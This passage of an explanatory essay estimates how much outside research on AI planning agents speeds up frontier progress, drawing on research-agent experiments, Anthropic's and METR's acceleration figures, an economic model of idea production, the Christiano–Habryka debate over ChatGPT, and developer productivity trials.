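WebDreamer's gain on web tasks dates from 2024, so it has a similar weakness as a guide to current agents. All these tests also use short tasks with clear answers. A harder test would measure whether planning code helps an agent make good use of several days.

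In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers. One paper is about the personas language models adopt, and the other is about detecting when a model for tabular data receives an unfamiliar kind of data. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate budget for GPUs. It could delegate work to other agents and keep a research log.

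Trial runs had shown that agents settled on an approach too early, so the researchers told them to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless another agent judged that they had explored enough. This didn't solve the problem. The agent working on personas planned to compare three methods over about 42 hours. After five hours, it had some encouraging results from one method and dropped the others. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

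These agents could write a reasonable plan, but they didn't follow it. When the team repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its Codex software, nearly all the same failures appeared. Since both the model and the scaffold changed, the repeat doesn't show how much each contributes to the failures, but it suggests that swapping one good general-purpose scaffold for another isn't enough to fix them. A scaffold built to make an agent follow its plan might do better, and an outside group could build one.

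### Research agents inside the labs

If agents can do research, a lab may no longer need outsiders to find planning methods. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a frontier model into research and engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training. Agents are much better at engineering than at research.

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In more than 90 percent of the work, Claude leads or does large portions of a task under close direction. It wasn't fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. About 30,000 agents ran at any one time on the company's most-used internal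 platform.

Anthropic compiled these figures itself from Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that no standard method exists for such measurements and that having AI rate AI-generated work is risky. Even if the 26 percent is accurate, it measures who does the work, so it doesn't show who has the ideas. If Claude ran every experiment at Anthropic but people chose them all, the company would be no more likely to think of a particular planning method.

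On 5 November, METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI but considered that figure very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful.

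If METR is right, better methods now contribute more to frontier progress than they did in Mertens and colleagues' data, but the labs' own staff and agents are finding many of them. METR learned that Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant. In informal polls, staff guessed that the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher writing for himself, argues that work other than coding limits how much a lab gains from faster coding. If coding takes half of a project's time, making it instantaneous can at most double the project's speed.

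Kirgis and colleagues' experiment tests the part of research that is left. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments without help. Most collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the original authors graded the two finished papers as conference reviewers would and rejected both, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

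The agents had ideas, including some that both research teams recognised as much like their own early hypotheses. But the agents tested these on small or artificial datasets, got weak results and gave up on them. After trying only a few signals, one agent then concluded that no useful signal of the kind it was looking for existed. When AI reviewers criticised the agents' papers, the agents mostly added caveats and carried on.

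For planning research, this suggests that a lab can easily replace an outsider's initial idea, but less easily the demonstration that it works. A lab's agent may well suggest training a world model in some new way, then abandon it after one poor experiment. A published paper showing that the method works would prevent that mistake. The evidence is thin, since it comes from two papers whose authors knew that an AI had written the submissions, and Anthropic already has stronger models than Opus 4.8. Kirgis and colleagues also point out that nobody knows how much frontier progress depends on open-ended research, as opposed to steadily raising a known score.

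Agents are good at raising a known score. One of the experiments Kirgis and colleagues list uses an automated loop to change a research agent's tools and instructions, test each change on separate benchmarks and keep those that help. A lab could run the same loop on planning scaffolds. An outside group that contributes a better prompt or a better rule for choosing among drafts is therefore easy to replace, even if its method gives a large gain.

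How much agents reduce an outside group's impact depends on which part of the lab's work they speed up. Take the university group's method from March, which the lab would otherwise have found in September and needs two months to build into an agent. Suppose research agents double the speed of some of this work:

| What the agents speed up | Ready with the paper | Ready without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
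| Nothing | May | November | 6 months |
| Building only | April | October | 6 months |
| Building and discovery | April | July | 3 months |

If agents help only with the engineering, the lab gets the method sooner with or without the paper, so the paper matters as much as before. Its impact shrinks only when agents also help the lab find the method. Evidence from Anthropic and from Kirgis and colleagues suggests that present agents are closer to the middle row, at least for ideas that take judgement to recognise. The last row is more realistic for improvements that an automatic test can confirm.

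For a few thousand dollars, the university can have an agent do weeks of engineering, but it can't rent the labs' unreleased models or run 30,000 agents at once. It also can't see the results of the labs' unpublished experiments. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts to METR's report partly by arguing that the details could give others a roadmap for going faster, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Although Anthropic can read the university's paper, the university may spend a year on a planning method that Anthropic's agents had working before the university started. The paper would then make a difference only to labs that didn't have the method yet.

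## How is a speedup estimate made?

A speedup estimate gives the number of days sooner that capable agents arrive because of outside planning research. It is based on guesses about who would have found what, and when. The calculation can start from the people who did the work, the money the work attracted, or a single idea and the date a lab would have had it anyway. The arithmetic is short in each case, and nearly all the difficulty is in finding the inputs.

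### Counting a group's share of the effort

Suppose that 10,000 researchers are trying to make AI more capable, and that 20 of them work in an outside planning group. (Both numbers are invented.) If the 20 had spent three years on something else, the field would have lost 0.2 percent of its workforce. Progress would have slowed by less than that, because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. Economists call this "stepping on toes", and usually model it by assuming that the speed of progress is proportional to $N^\lambda$, where $N$ is the number of researchers. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if $\lambda$ is 1, raises it by about 41 percent if $\lambda$ is 0.5, and has no effect if $\lambda$ is 0.

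Taking away $n$ researchers then slows progress by

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)^{\lambda} \approx \lambda\,\frac{n}{N}$$

With $\lambda$ = 0.5, the slowdown is 0.5 × 20/10,000, or 0.1 percent. Three years have 1,095 days, so by the end the field is about 1.1 days behind where it would have been with the group. In general, for a period of $D$ days,

$$\Delta t \approx \lambda\,\frac{n}{N}\,D$$

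The approximation works well for small groups but understates the effect of large ones. If half of the 10,000 people left, the approximation would give a slowdown of 25 percent, while the exact expression gives 29 percent. As with the March and April groups, the effects of separate groups don't add up to the effect of all of them together. If the field consisted of 500 groups of 20, their individual effects would sum to only half of all progress.

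### Where λ comes from

The exponent comes from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta} I^{\lambda}$$

$A$ is the level of technology, which for AI could be the efficiency of training methods. $I$ is the research input, here the number of researchers, and $\theta$ is a constant. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology improves.

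The delay formula has no $\beta$ in it, which looks like an oversight but isn't. Rearranging the law gives

$$A(D)^{\beta} = A(0)^{\beta} + \theta\beta\int_0^{D} I^{\lambda}\,dt$$

To reach a given level of technology, the field must build up a fixed total of $I^\lambda$. If a steady workforce's daily contribution to that total is 0.1 percent smaller, it needs 0.1 percent more days, however steeply ideas get harder to find.

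$\lambda$ is very hard to measure because research input and technology usually grow together. Between 1948 and 2014, productivity in the United States grew by about 1.41 percent a year and research input by 5.15 percent. When both grow steadily, researchers can estimate only the ratio $\lambda/\beta$, which is about 0.27 here. A $\lambda$ of 1 with a $\beta$ of 3.7 fits the averages as well as a $\lambda$ of 0.5 with a $\beta$ of 1.8. To tell them apart, researchers need years in which research input and productivity moved differently, and there were few. Erdil and colleagues calculate that the 67 years of data contain about as much information about $\lambda$ as three independent observations. Their best fit is 1.33, with a standard error of about 0.8, and they can't rule out zero.

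Sequeira and Neves (2020) pooled many studies in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* and found a lower average, around 0.2, which would mean doubling research resources speeds progress by only about 15 percent. The estimates tend to be higher in studies that measure resources by labour, so 0.2 is probably too low for a formula that counts people. Sequeira and Neves also found some evidence of publication bias, and the studies are about innovation in general rather than AI.

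Others assume a value for $\lambda$. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 3/4, following earlier work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, who assumed that $\lambda$ is 1 in their best-known estimate of $\beta$. The 0.5 in the example has no better support than these values.

AI researchers also need computers. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) applies $\lambda$ to people and research compute combined. If 0.2 percent of the people leave, the chips are still there, so the combined input falls by less than 0.2 percent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows how to calculate how much less. If a lab divides its budget as well as it can, 1 percent more of any input raises the combined input by 1 percent times that input's share of the cost. The paper cites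 an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. On that figure, losing the 20 researchers lowers the combined input by 0.067 percent and delays progress by about nine hours instead of 1.1 days.

This correction is only right if $\lambda$ describes the combined input. If a study counts only researchers, its estimate of their effect may already include some of the effect of their equipment, or may omit it, depending on how the two inputs grew. Anyone using another study's $\lambda$ therefore needs to check which input it describes before multiplying by a third.

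### How many researchers are there?

In a 2023 talk at Anthropic, Tom Davidson, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, said that "mere hundreds" of people worked on advancing the labs' best systems. That number is out of date. Anthropic alone now has thousands of employees, though not all are researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report estimates that frontier labs' staff grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and they ask labs to publish separate counts of researchers and engineers.

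Even with better staff records, anyone making an estimate would have to decide whom to count. Erdil and colleagues give the example of chess programs, where the research input could be the few people who work on the best programs or everyone who studies game-playing software. For planning agents, $N$ could likewise be a few hundred specialists or everyone who publishes on machine learning. A narrow count makes each person look more important, and it tends to grow faster because a new specialty starts with almost no one.

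The 20 outsiders must also belong to the group that $N$ counts, so $N$ can't be the number of lab employees. If $N$ includes all machine learning researchers, the calculation gives a student with one graphics card the same weight as the head of a frontier lab's agent team. Measuring both numbers in average-researcher equivalents would avoid this. An outside group of 20 that can't test its ideas on large models might then count as five, while a group with an unusually good idea might count as 100. But no survey supplies these weights, and choosing a group's weight with confidence requires already having a good idea of its impact.

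The count $N$ also changes while the group is working. If $N$ starts at 10,000 and triples every year while the outside group stays at 20, the group's share falls to a ninth of its original size by the third year. Calculating the loss for each year and adding the results gives about half a day of lost progress, compared with 1.1 days if the field stayed the same size.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that imperfect measures of research labour could bias estimates of the returns to AI research in either direction. It adds that most such estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, including better scaffolding for tool use. Much outside planning research is work on such scaffolding, so a good estimate for training methods might not apply to it.

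### From better methods to better agents

The 1.1 days is a delay in finding better methods. AI also improves because companies buy more chips, and they would go on doing so without the 20 researchers. If compute grows on its own schedule, only part of progress slows down. That part is

$$\sigma = \frac{g_A}{g_A + g_T}$$

where $g_A$ and $g_T$ are the growth rates of training efficiency and training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that efficiency triples each year and that compute grows four- to fivefold. Taking 4.5 for compute, $\sigma$ is $\ln 3/(\ln 3 + \ln 4.5)$, or about 0.42. In 2023, Davidson guessed that better software of all kinds had driven about half of the previous five years' progress, which is close.

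A milestone that depends on both methods and compute would therefore arrive about half a day late, rather than 1.1 days. The adjustment is smaller for milestones that depend mostly on scaffolding, such as an agent that can keep to a plan for several days, and larger for those that depend mostly on a bigger model.

### Christiano's estimate of his own effect

Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during that period, and perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer. He called the percentage a wild guess.

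The two figures agree. The four calendar years from 2017 to 2020 have 1,461 days, and 0.3 percent of that is 4.4 days. If "a few tenths" means 0.2 to 0.4 percent, the range is about three to six days. This only checks Christiano's arithmetic, since he may well have calculated one figure from the other. It also assumes that none of the days gained by 2020 were lost, though Christiano expects slower progress later to offset much of such a gain.

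Christiano also guessed that he was among the top 100 people accelerating AI but not the top 10, which allows a rougher check. In a field of 10,000 people where each person's contribution is inversely proportional to their rank, the 11th person would supply about 0.9 percent of the total effort and the 100th about 0.1 percent. With $\lambda$ = 0.5, removing the 11th person would slow progress by about 0.5 percent, and removing the 100th would slow it by about 0.05 percent. Christiano's estimate of a few tenths of a percent falls in the upper part of this range, so his two guesses are compatible under this rule, though nobody has shown that contributions to AI follow it.

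His estimate for himself is two to four times the 0.1 percent that the formula gives for 20 average researchers. That isn't absurd for someone who led work on a new training method at a frontier lab with plenty of compute, but applying his figure to a typical outside planning group would be a mistake.

### Counting the money

Some work speeds up AI mainly by attracting investment. A convincing demonstration of a planning agent might persuade investors to put more money into the labs, and what the labs buy with that money could speed up AI more than the planning method itself. Christiano and Habryka argued in these terms about the effect of ChatGPT's launch.

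The calculation expresses the extra money as a percentage of total spending, then treats that percentage as a temporary increase in research effort:

$$\Delta t \approx \lambda\,\frac{u\,\Delta S}{S}\,D$$

| Input | Invented value | Where a figure could come from |
|---|---|---|
| $\Delta S$, spending that would not otherwise have happened | $1 billion | Funding announcements, interviews with investors |
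| $S$, total spending in the same period | $200 billion | Company accounts and share-sale filings |
| $u$, research bought by an extra dollar compared with an average dollar | 0.5 | Chip prices, salaries, labs' budgets |
| $\lambda$, effect of research effort on the speed of progress | 0.5 | Studies of research productivity |
| $D$, how long the extra spending lasts | 365 days | Dates of investments and of likely later ones |

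In this example, spending rises by 0.5 percent and research effort by 0.25 percent. Progress is 0.125 percent faster for a year, which puts it 0.46 days, or about 11 hours, ahead.

The factor $u$ is included because, as Erdil and colleagues point out, doubling spending needn't double the research input. Labs with more to spend may bid up salaries and chip prices, and the last person they hire may be less productive than the average one. Cunningham and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the growth in prices from the growth in spending, but they know of no ready-made price index that suits AI research, in which compute gets cheaper quickly and wages don't. They also found no data series showing how labs' total research spending has changed over time.

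The same factor also depends on where the money goes. If investors fund data centres that serve chatbot customers, most of the money does little for research at first, and $u$ is close to zero. If the money goes straight to a lab that spends it all on training better agents, $u$ could be greater than 1. For the same reason, $S$ and $\Delta S$ must cover the same activities. Dividing an investment in one research lab by the whole technology industry's spending on AI gives a small percentage, but $u$ should then be large.

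The most speculative input is usually $\Delta S$, because nobody sees what investors would have done without a given planning demonstration. Investors who put in money in March because of the demonstration might have invested in September after seeing a lab's own product. Christiano suggested asking how much investment the demonstration brought forward, and by how long. If the extra spending would have begun six months later anyway, $D$ is six months, even if the spending continues for years.

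Finally, the formula treats total research effort as constant, when it has been growing fast. Suppose effort grows at a rate $g$, and a lasting increase of a fraction $p$ begins today. Jones's law then gives a lead after time $D$ of

$$\Delta t \approx \frac{p}{g}\left(1 - e^{-\lambda g D}\right)$$

When $D$ is short, this is almost the same as $\lambda p D$, but over time the lead levels off at $p/g$. Cunningham and colleagues assume in their calibration that research effort triples every year, or grows by 1 percent about every 3.3 days. A permanent 1 percent increase is therefore like moving the whole spending schedule forward by 3.3 days, and it can never put AI more than 3.3 days ahead. The simpler formula, $\lambda p D$, would add 1.8 days every year without limit. After three years it gives a lead of 5.5 days, while the formula with growth gives 2.7.

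### Following one idea

A planning paper may matter far more than its authors' share of the workforce suggests, or it may not matter at all. To estimate one paper's effect, it helps to compare when a lab would have the idea working with the paper and without it.

Suppose an outside paper lets a lab get a planning method working on day 60 instead of day 180, and the method improves the lab's agents as much as ten days of ordinary progress would. (All three figures are invented.) As with the method published in March, the agents are ten days ahead of where they would otherwise have been during the 120-day lead time, and no longer ahead afterwards.

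| When agents would pass the milestone if nobody ever found the method | With the paper | Without the paper | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 30 | Day 30 | Day 30 | None |
| Day 100 | Day 90 | Day 100 | 10 days |
| Day 400 | Day 390 | Day 390 | None |

The method brings the last milestone forward by ten days, but the paper doesn't, because the lab has the method long before then with or without the paper. The long lead time makes it more likely that some milestone will fall inside the window, but it doesn't increase that milestone's speedup, which can't exceed the ten days the method saves. If the lead time were only four days, the limit would be four days.

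This lead is temporary, but it could matter a good deal if something important happened in those 120 days, such as an agent first becoming able to run a cyberattack without help. By itself, the lead changes nothing for someone concerned about a much more capable system several years away.

To bring the distant milestone forward, the early gain has to speed up further research. Suppose the lab uses its improved agents to write code and run experiments, and its research goes 1 percent faster during the 120 days. The result is

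$$\Delta t = \delta L = 0.01 \times 120 = 1.2 \text{ days}$$

where $L$ is the lead time and $\delta$ is the increase in research speed, again an invented figure. By day 180 the lab has done 121.2 days' worth of research in 120 days. Its research then goes at the same speed as it would have without the paper, but it keeps the extra results. The distant milestone arrives 1.2 days sooner, so this speedup is lasting.

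Agents that are ten days ahead during the window could speed up research by much more than 1 percent, or not at all, depending on what the planning method is good for. A method that helps agents debug training code could speed up a lab's research, while one that only helps them compare prices on shopping sites probably wouldn't.

### How much could better agents speed research?

Cunningham and colleagues offer a starting point for $\delta$. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher on it than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. If the whole gain came from those 16 points, each point multiplied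 productivity by $4^{1/16}$, an increase of about 9 percent.

At that rate, a planning method worth about a ninth of a point would raise research effort by 1 percent. With $\lambda$ = 0.5, research would go 0.5 percent faster, and the 120-day lead would produce a lasting gain of 0.6 days. The hypothetical 1 percent speedup would require a method worth a little less than a quarter of a point.

The real effect is probably smaller, because Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, and human labor is only part of the input to research. But 9 percent is an average over the whole period, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the benefit per point to be rising as agents take on more of the work. A planning method could also help research more than its effect on a general index suggests, since most benchmarks don't require an agent to manage a long project.

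### Does the lead grow as AI improves AI?

A small head start won't necessarily grow just because better agents help build still better ones. Cunningham and colleagues work out when this feedback would make progress speed up without any growth in staff or compute, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. In their model, each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by at least 15 percent for this to happen. The rough estimate is 9 percent, so progress would gradually slow if staff and compute stopped growing.

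If progress depends only on what researchers have already found, a lead measured in days stays the same whether progress speeds up or slows down. A lab that is 1.2 days ahead follows the same path 1.2 days earlier.

A toy example from Davidson's talk helps to show this. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after three papers it has made itself efficient enough to run two copies on the same chips. In his optimistic version, the next doubling takes four more papers, which two copies finish in two months. In the pessimistic version, it takes eight papers and four months. Now let an outside group supply one of the first three papers:

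| | Second doubling without outside help | With one outside paper | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next doubling takes 4 papers | Month 5 | Month 4 | 1 month |
| Next doubling takes 8 papers | Month 7 | Month 6 | 1 month |

The lead stays at one month in both cases, but it corresponds to a growing amount of extra capability in the first and a shrinking amount in the second. Real labs may later lose part of such a lead because they also rely on new chips and staff, which arrive on a separate schedule.

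In this example, the outside group's paper is entirely replaceable, since the AI would have written it the following month. It still leaves a lasting gain because the AI can spend that month on the next problem. An outside planning paper can save a lab's staff work in the same way, even if the method does not speed up research. Suppose it spares ten lab researchers, in the field of 10,000, a year of searching. With $\lambda$ = 0.5, their freed time is worth 0.5 × 10/10,000 × 365 days, or a little over four hours. The saving is smaller if the lab has to repeat most of the experiments before trusting the result, and there is none if nobody at the lab was going to look for the method.

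### Adding the results together

The share-of-effort method gave 1.1 days for a group of 20, and tracing the effect of one of the group's papers might give 1.2. Adding these to credit the group with 2.3 days would be wrong because both estimates include that paper. The first covers everything the group did in three years and assumes that its members were about as useful as other researchers. The second covers only the paper, in more detail. The two numbers are close only because of the invented inputs. If the detailed estimate is more reliable, it should replace the paper's share of the first estimate.

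An effect on investment is easier to add. The share-of-effort method removes the group and leaves everyone else at work, so it doesn't count researchers a lab hired with money the group's demonstration attracted. But that money may also have paid for the agents that made research 1 percent faster during the 120 days. In that case, the investment estimate and the single-idea estimate would both count the gain, and someone has to decide which one should include it.

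## How far can speedup estimates be trusted?

In early 2023, Christiano and Habryka each estimated how much sooner powerful AI would arrive because OpenAI had released ChatGPT. Christiano said one to four weeks, and Habryka said eight to sixteen. Their ranges don't overlap, even though they had the same public information and had already talked through many of each other's assumptions. ChatGPT's effect was also easier to estimate than a planning paper's would be, because everyone could see the product, its users and the rush of investment that followed, while a planning paper leaves much less evidence.

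### One release, two estimates

Habryka claimed that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano called this totally unreasonable. Habryka then explained that he put all AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, including internal spending at companies such as Google and Microsoft. Christiano hadn't realised his definition was so broad, and was then willing to accept an increase of 2 to 5 percent.

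Little evidence supports the $10 billion figure itself. Habryka guessed that AI investment varies by about half from year to year and that successful products explain half of this variation, or $50–125 billion. ChatGPT would have to account for 8 to 20 percent of that to reach $10 billion, which seemed right to him for the biggest AI product in years. Another participant thought the totals were far too high, reasoning that a company that invested $50 billion in a year and spent a third of it on salaries averaging $300,000 would be paying about 55,000 people to work on AI, when companies of this kind employed only 100,000 to 200,000 people altogether.

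Even with the 2 to 5 percent agreed, the answer in days depends on how long the extra money lasts and what it buys. A lasting increase in research effort gives the lead of about $p/g$ described earlier, or more exactly $\ln(1+p)/g$. Three assumptions then give very different results:

| Assumption about the extra 2 to 5 percent | Days gained |
|---|---|
| Lasts 3.5 months, because GPT-4 would have attracted the money anyway | 1 to 2 |
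| Lasts permanently | 7 to 16 |
| Lasts permanently, and each dollar does 3 to 5 times as much as an average one | 19 to 74 |

*Calculated with research effort tripling each year and, in the first row, a λ of 0.5.*

Christiano guessed that a 2 to 5 percent increase in total investment would speed up progress by one or two weeks, which agrees with the middle row. The last row uses Habryka's multiplier. He thought much of the new money would go to companies aiming directly at general AI, where it would matter far more than money spent on applications. The multiplier raises the result to between 3 and 11 weeks, which explains a good part of the gap between the two men's estimates. Habryka also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies.

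The first row follows from Christiano's view that people were underestimating language models and would have realized this soon, probably when GPT-4 appeared. His own estimate is well above the figure in that row. He thought ChatGPT had sped things up in ways besides attracting money, but he didn't quantify them.

### Three to five months from one company

Later in 2023, a commenter on an online forum went much further, guessing that Anthropic's existence had brought powerful AI three to five months closer over the previous nine months, mostly because competition had pushed OpenAI to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 early. The commenter called the figure vague but thought it was, if anything, too low, because early gains would compound.

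The post's author replied that it is a big leap to conclude that releasing a product some months early makes transformative AI arrive the same number of months early. If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, the author argued, research would have continued, mostly at companies that already had enough money to work at nearly full speed, and GPT-4 would have been just as impressive when it came out. The two made different assumptions about what attracts money and talent. If investors take a fixed time to respond once excitement starts, starting it three months early brings everything they fund forward by three months. But if they respond to how good the best system is, an early release changes little. The post's author expected the truth to lie in between, and couldn't see how bringing a set of events forward by three months could bring the final result forward by more than three.

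The Anthropic estimate of three to five months (13 to 22 weeks) is also hard to reconcile with the ChatGPT estimates. Releasing ChatGPT a little earlier can't have produced a larger speedup than releasing it at all, which Christiano estimated at four weeks or less. Anyone who accepts his figure would have to attribute at least nine more weeks to GPT-4's release date or some other effect of Anthropic's existence.

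### Claims that add up to too much

Christiano objected more generally to large claims of this kind. If ChatGPT deserves so much credit, then so do OpenAI's existence, Microsoft's willingness to invest in it, Google's early decision not to scale up its language models aggressively, the surprising effectiveness of transformers, and many other things. He said these influences have to add up to 100 percent of the variation in AI investment, and that Habryka's way of assigning credit would bring the total to something like 100,000 percent.

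He later corrected this argument in Habryka's favour. Variances add up to 100 percent, but effect sizes don't. If $n$ independent events each push investment up or down by an amount $e$, the typical variation $\sigma$ in the total is given by

$$\sigma^2 = n e^2$$

If investment typically varies by $100 billion, 100 independent events that each move it by $10 billion could account for that variation, because the variances of independent effects add and 100 × 10² = 100². The sizes of these effects sum to $1,000 billion, ten times the variation, but some raise investment and others lower it, so most of this cancels out.

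The same check works for time. Suppose that events like ChatGPT's release make the arrival date of powerful AI uncertain by about a year. That leaves room for about 18 independent events that each shift the date by 12 weeks, the middle of Habryka's range, or about 430 that each shift it by two and a half weeks, the middle of Christiano's. Habryka's estimate therefore passes the check, as long as few other events were as important. If 200 research teams each claimed that their planning paper had moved the date by three months, most of them would have to be wrong.

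This works only if the events are independent. Microsoft, for example, invested in OpenAI partly because of what OpenAI had already built. When events push in the same direction, it takes fewer of them to account for all the variation. Credit can also overlap legitimately. ChatGPT needed both a capable model and a web page where anyone could try it. Removing either would have removed nearly all of the effect, so the credit for the two adds up to almost 200 percent. A total that is too high is a reason to look for overlaps like this, but it doesn't show which estimate is wrong, if any is.

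### A 600-fold range

For a single planning idea, the lasting speedup is the lead time multiplied by the increase in research speed during that time. Low and high values for each input, none of them absurd, give a very wide range:

| Lead time | Research 0.1% faster | Research 1% faster | Research 5% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.03 days | 0.3 days | 1.5 days |
| 120 days | 0.12 days | 1.2 days | 6 days |
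| 365 days | 0.37 days | 3.7 days | 18 days |

The results range from 43 minutes to about two and a half weeks, which is roughly 600 times as long. Knowing the exact effect on research speed would narrow this to a 12-fold range, so it is more valuable to know than the exact lead time, which would still leave a 50-fold range.

The two inputs are unlikely to both be at their extremes. Suppose the lead time and the effect on research speed are independent, their logarithms follow bell curves, and each has a 90 percent chance of falling within its range in the table. The speedup then has a 90 percent chance of falling between about 0.07 and 7.5 days, a roughly 100-fold range. But the inputs may well be related. More people look for an obviously useful idea, so a large effect on research speed would tend to come with a short lead time, which would narrow the range. A strange idea that turns out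 to be important could have both a long lead time and a large effect.

Parts of these inputs are measurable, but every one of them also depends on something that nobody can observe:

| Input | What someone could measure | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | Publication date and, if the lab discloses it, the date of first use | When the lab would have had the idea by itself |
| Better agents | Task success with and without the method | Whether the gain survives in the lab's newest agent |
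| Faster research | Time to finish coding tasks with and without the agent | How much faster coding speeds up research |
| Extra investment | Dates and sizes of deals | What investors would otherwise have done |

Careful measurement in the middle column doesn't make the right-hand column more certain. A calculation that combines a benchmark gain of 13.2 percentage points with a guessed lead time of "about a year" is no more reliable than the guess.

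### When one case supplies most of the average

Under the same bell-curve assumption, the typical speedup is about 0.7 days, but a few very large values pull the average up to 2.0 days. The gap widens as the inputs become more uncertain. The typical value is the better guide to what will probably happen after one group publishes, but funders need the average.

The average speedup per paper is very hard to learn from experience. Suppose one planning paper in 100 brings powerful AI 18 days closer and the other 99 do nothing, so the true average is 0.18 days. An evaluator who traces the effects of 50 papers has a 61 percent chance of finding no successes and putting the average at zero. One success among the 50 would put the estimate at 0.36 days, twice the true figure, and more successes would put it higher still, so no sample of 50 can give the right answer.

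Rare effects may also explain some of the disagreement over ChatGPT, because both men were estimating averages over what might have happened. Someone might give a 90 percent chance that the release gained two and a half weeks, and a 10 percent chance that it set off a race worth 80 weeks. Their average would be a little over ten weeks, well inside Habryka's range, even though they agree with Christiano about the most likely outcome. Most of that average comes from the 10 percent chance of a race, and nothing anyone has observed rules out a chance of 2 percent or 20 percent instead. Habryka argued that effects of this kind are very uneven, so people will often underestimate the single biggest case. His argument is a reason to take a high estimate for ChatGPT seriously, but it doesn't support a high estimate for an ordinary planning paper.

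### Developers who misjudged their own speed

People who use an AI tool every day might seem well placed to say how much faster it makes them. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested this in a randomised trial for METR. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real jobs they needed to do, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then usually decided whether they could use AI for that job. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. The researchers measured the change in time as

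$$S = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{time with AI allowed}]}{\mathbb{E}[\text{time with AI disallowed}]} - 1$$

so a negative value means that AI saved time.

| Source | Change in completion time |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | −38% |
| Measured result | +19% |

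The developers could tell a long job from a short one, and their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But they misjudged how much difference AI made, and weeks of experience barely changed their estimates. One likely reason is that nobody did the same task twice. A developer who finished a bug fix in 90 minutes with AI had to imagine how long it would have taken without it. A lab researcher who says "we would have had that idea by the autumn" also has to imagine what would have happened, over a much longer period.

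The slowdown doesn't apply everywhere. These developers knew their code extremely well and their projects had strict standards, which left AI less room to help. With so few tasks, the slowdown could be anywhere from 2 to 39 percent. In an earlier trial, *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers wrote a simple web server in JavaScript, and those with GitHub's Copilot assistant finished 56 percent faster. Participants estimated their gain at only about 35 percent, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026). Since people can err in either direction, lowering every self-report by a fixed amount won't correct the errors.

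In August 2025, METR began a second study with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ten developers who returned from the first study took 18 percent less time with AI, and the 47 newcomers took 4 percent less. Both results are consistent with no effect. The researchers consider both estimates unreliable and probably too low, because some developers refused to join a study that would make them do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Among those who did join, 30 to 50 percent held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. As developers rely more on AI, it becomes harder to measure how they would work without it. A later reanalysis, *Assessing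 heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated speedups from 5 to 25 percent, depending on how it weighted tasks and developers.

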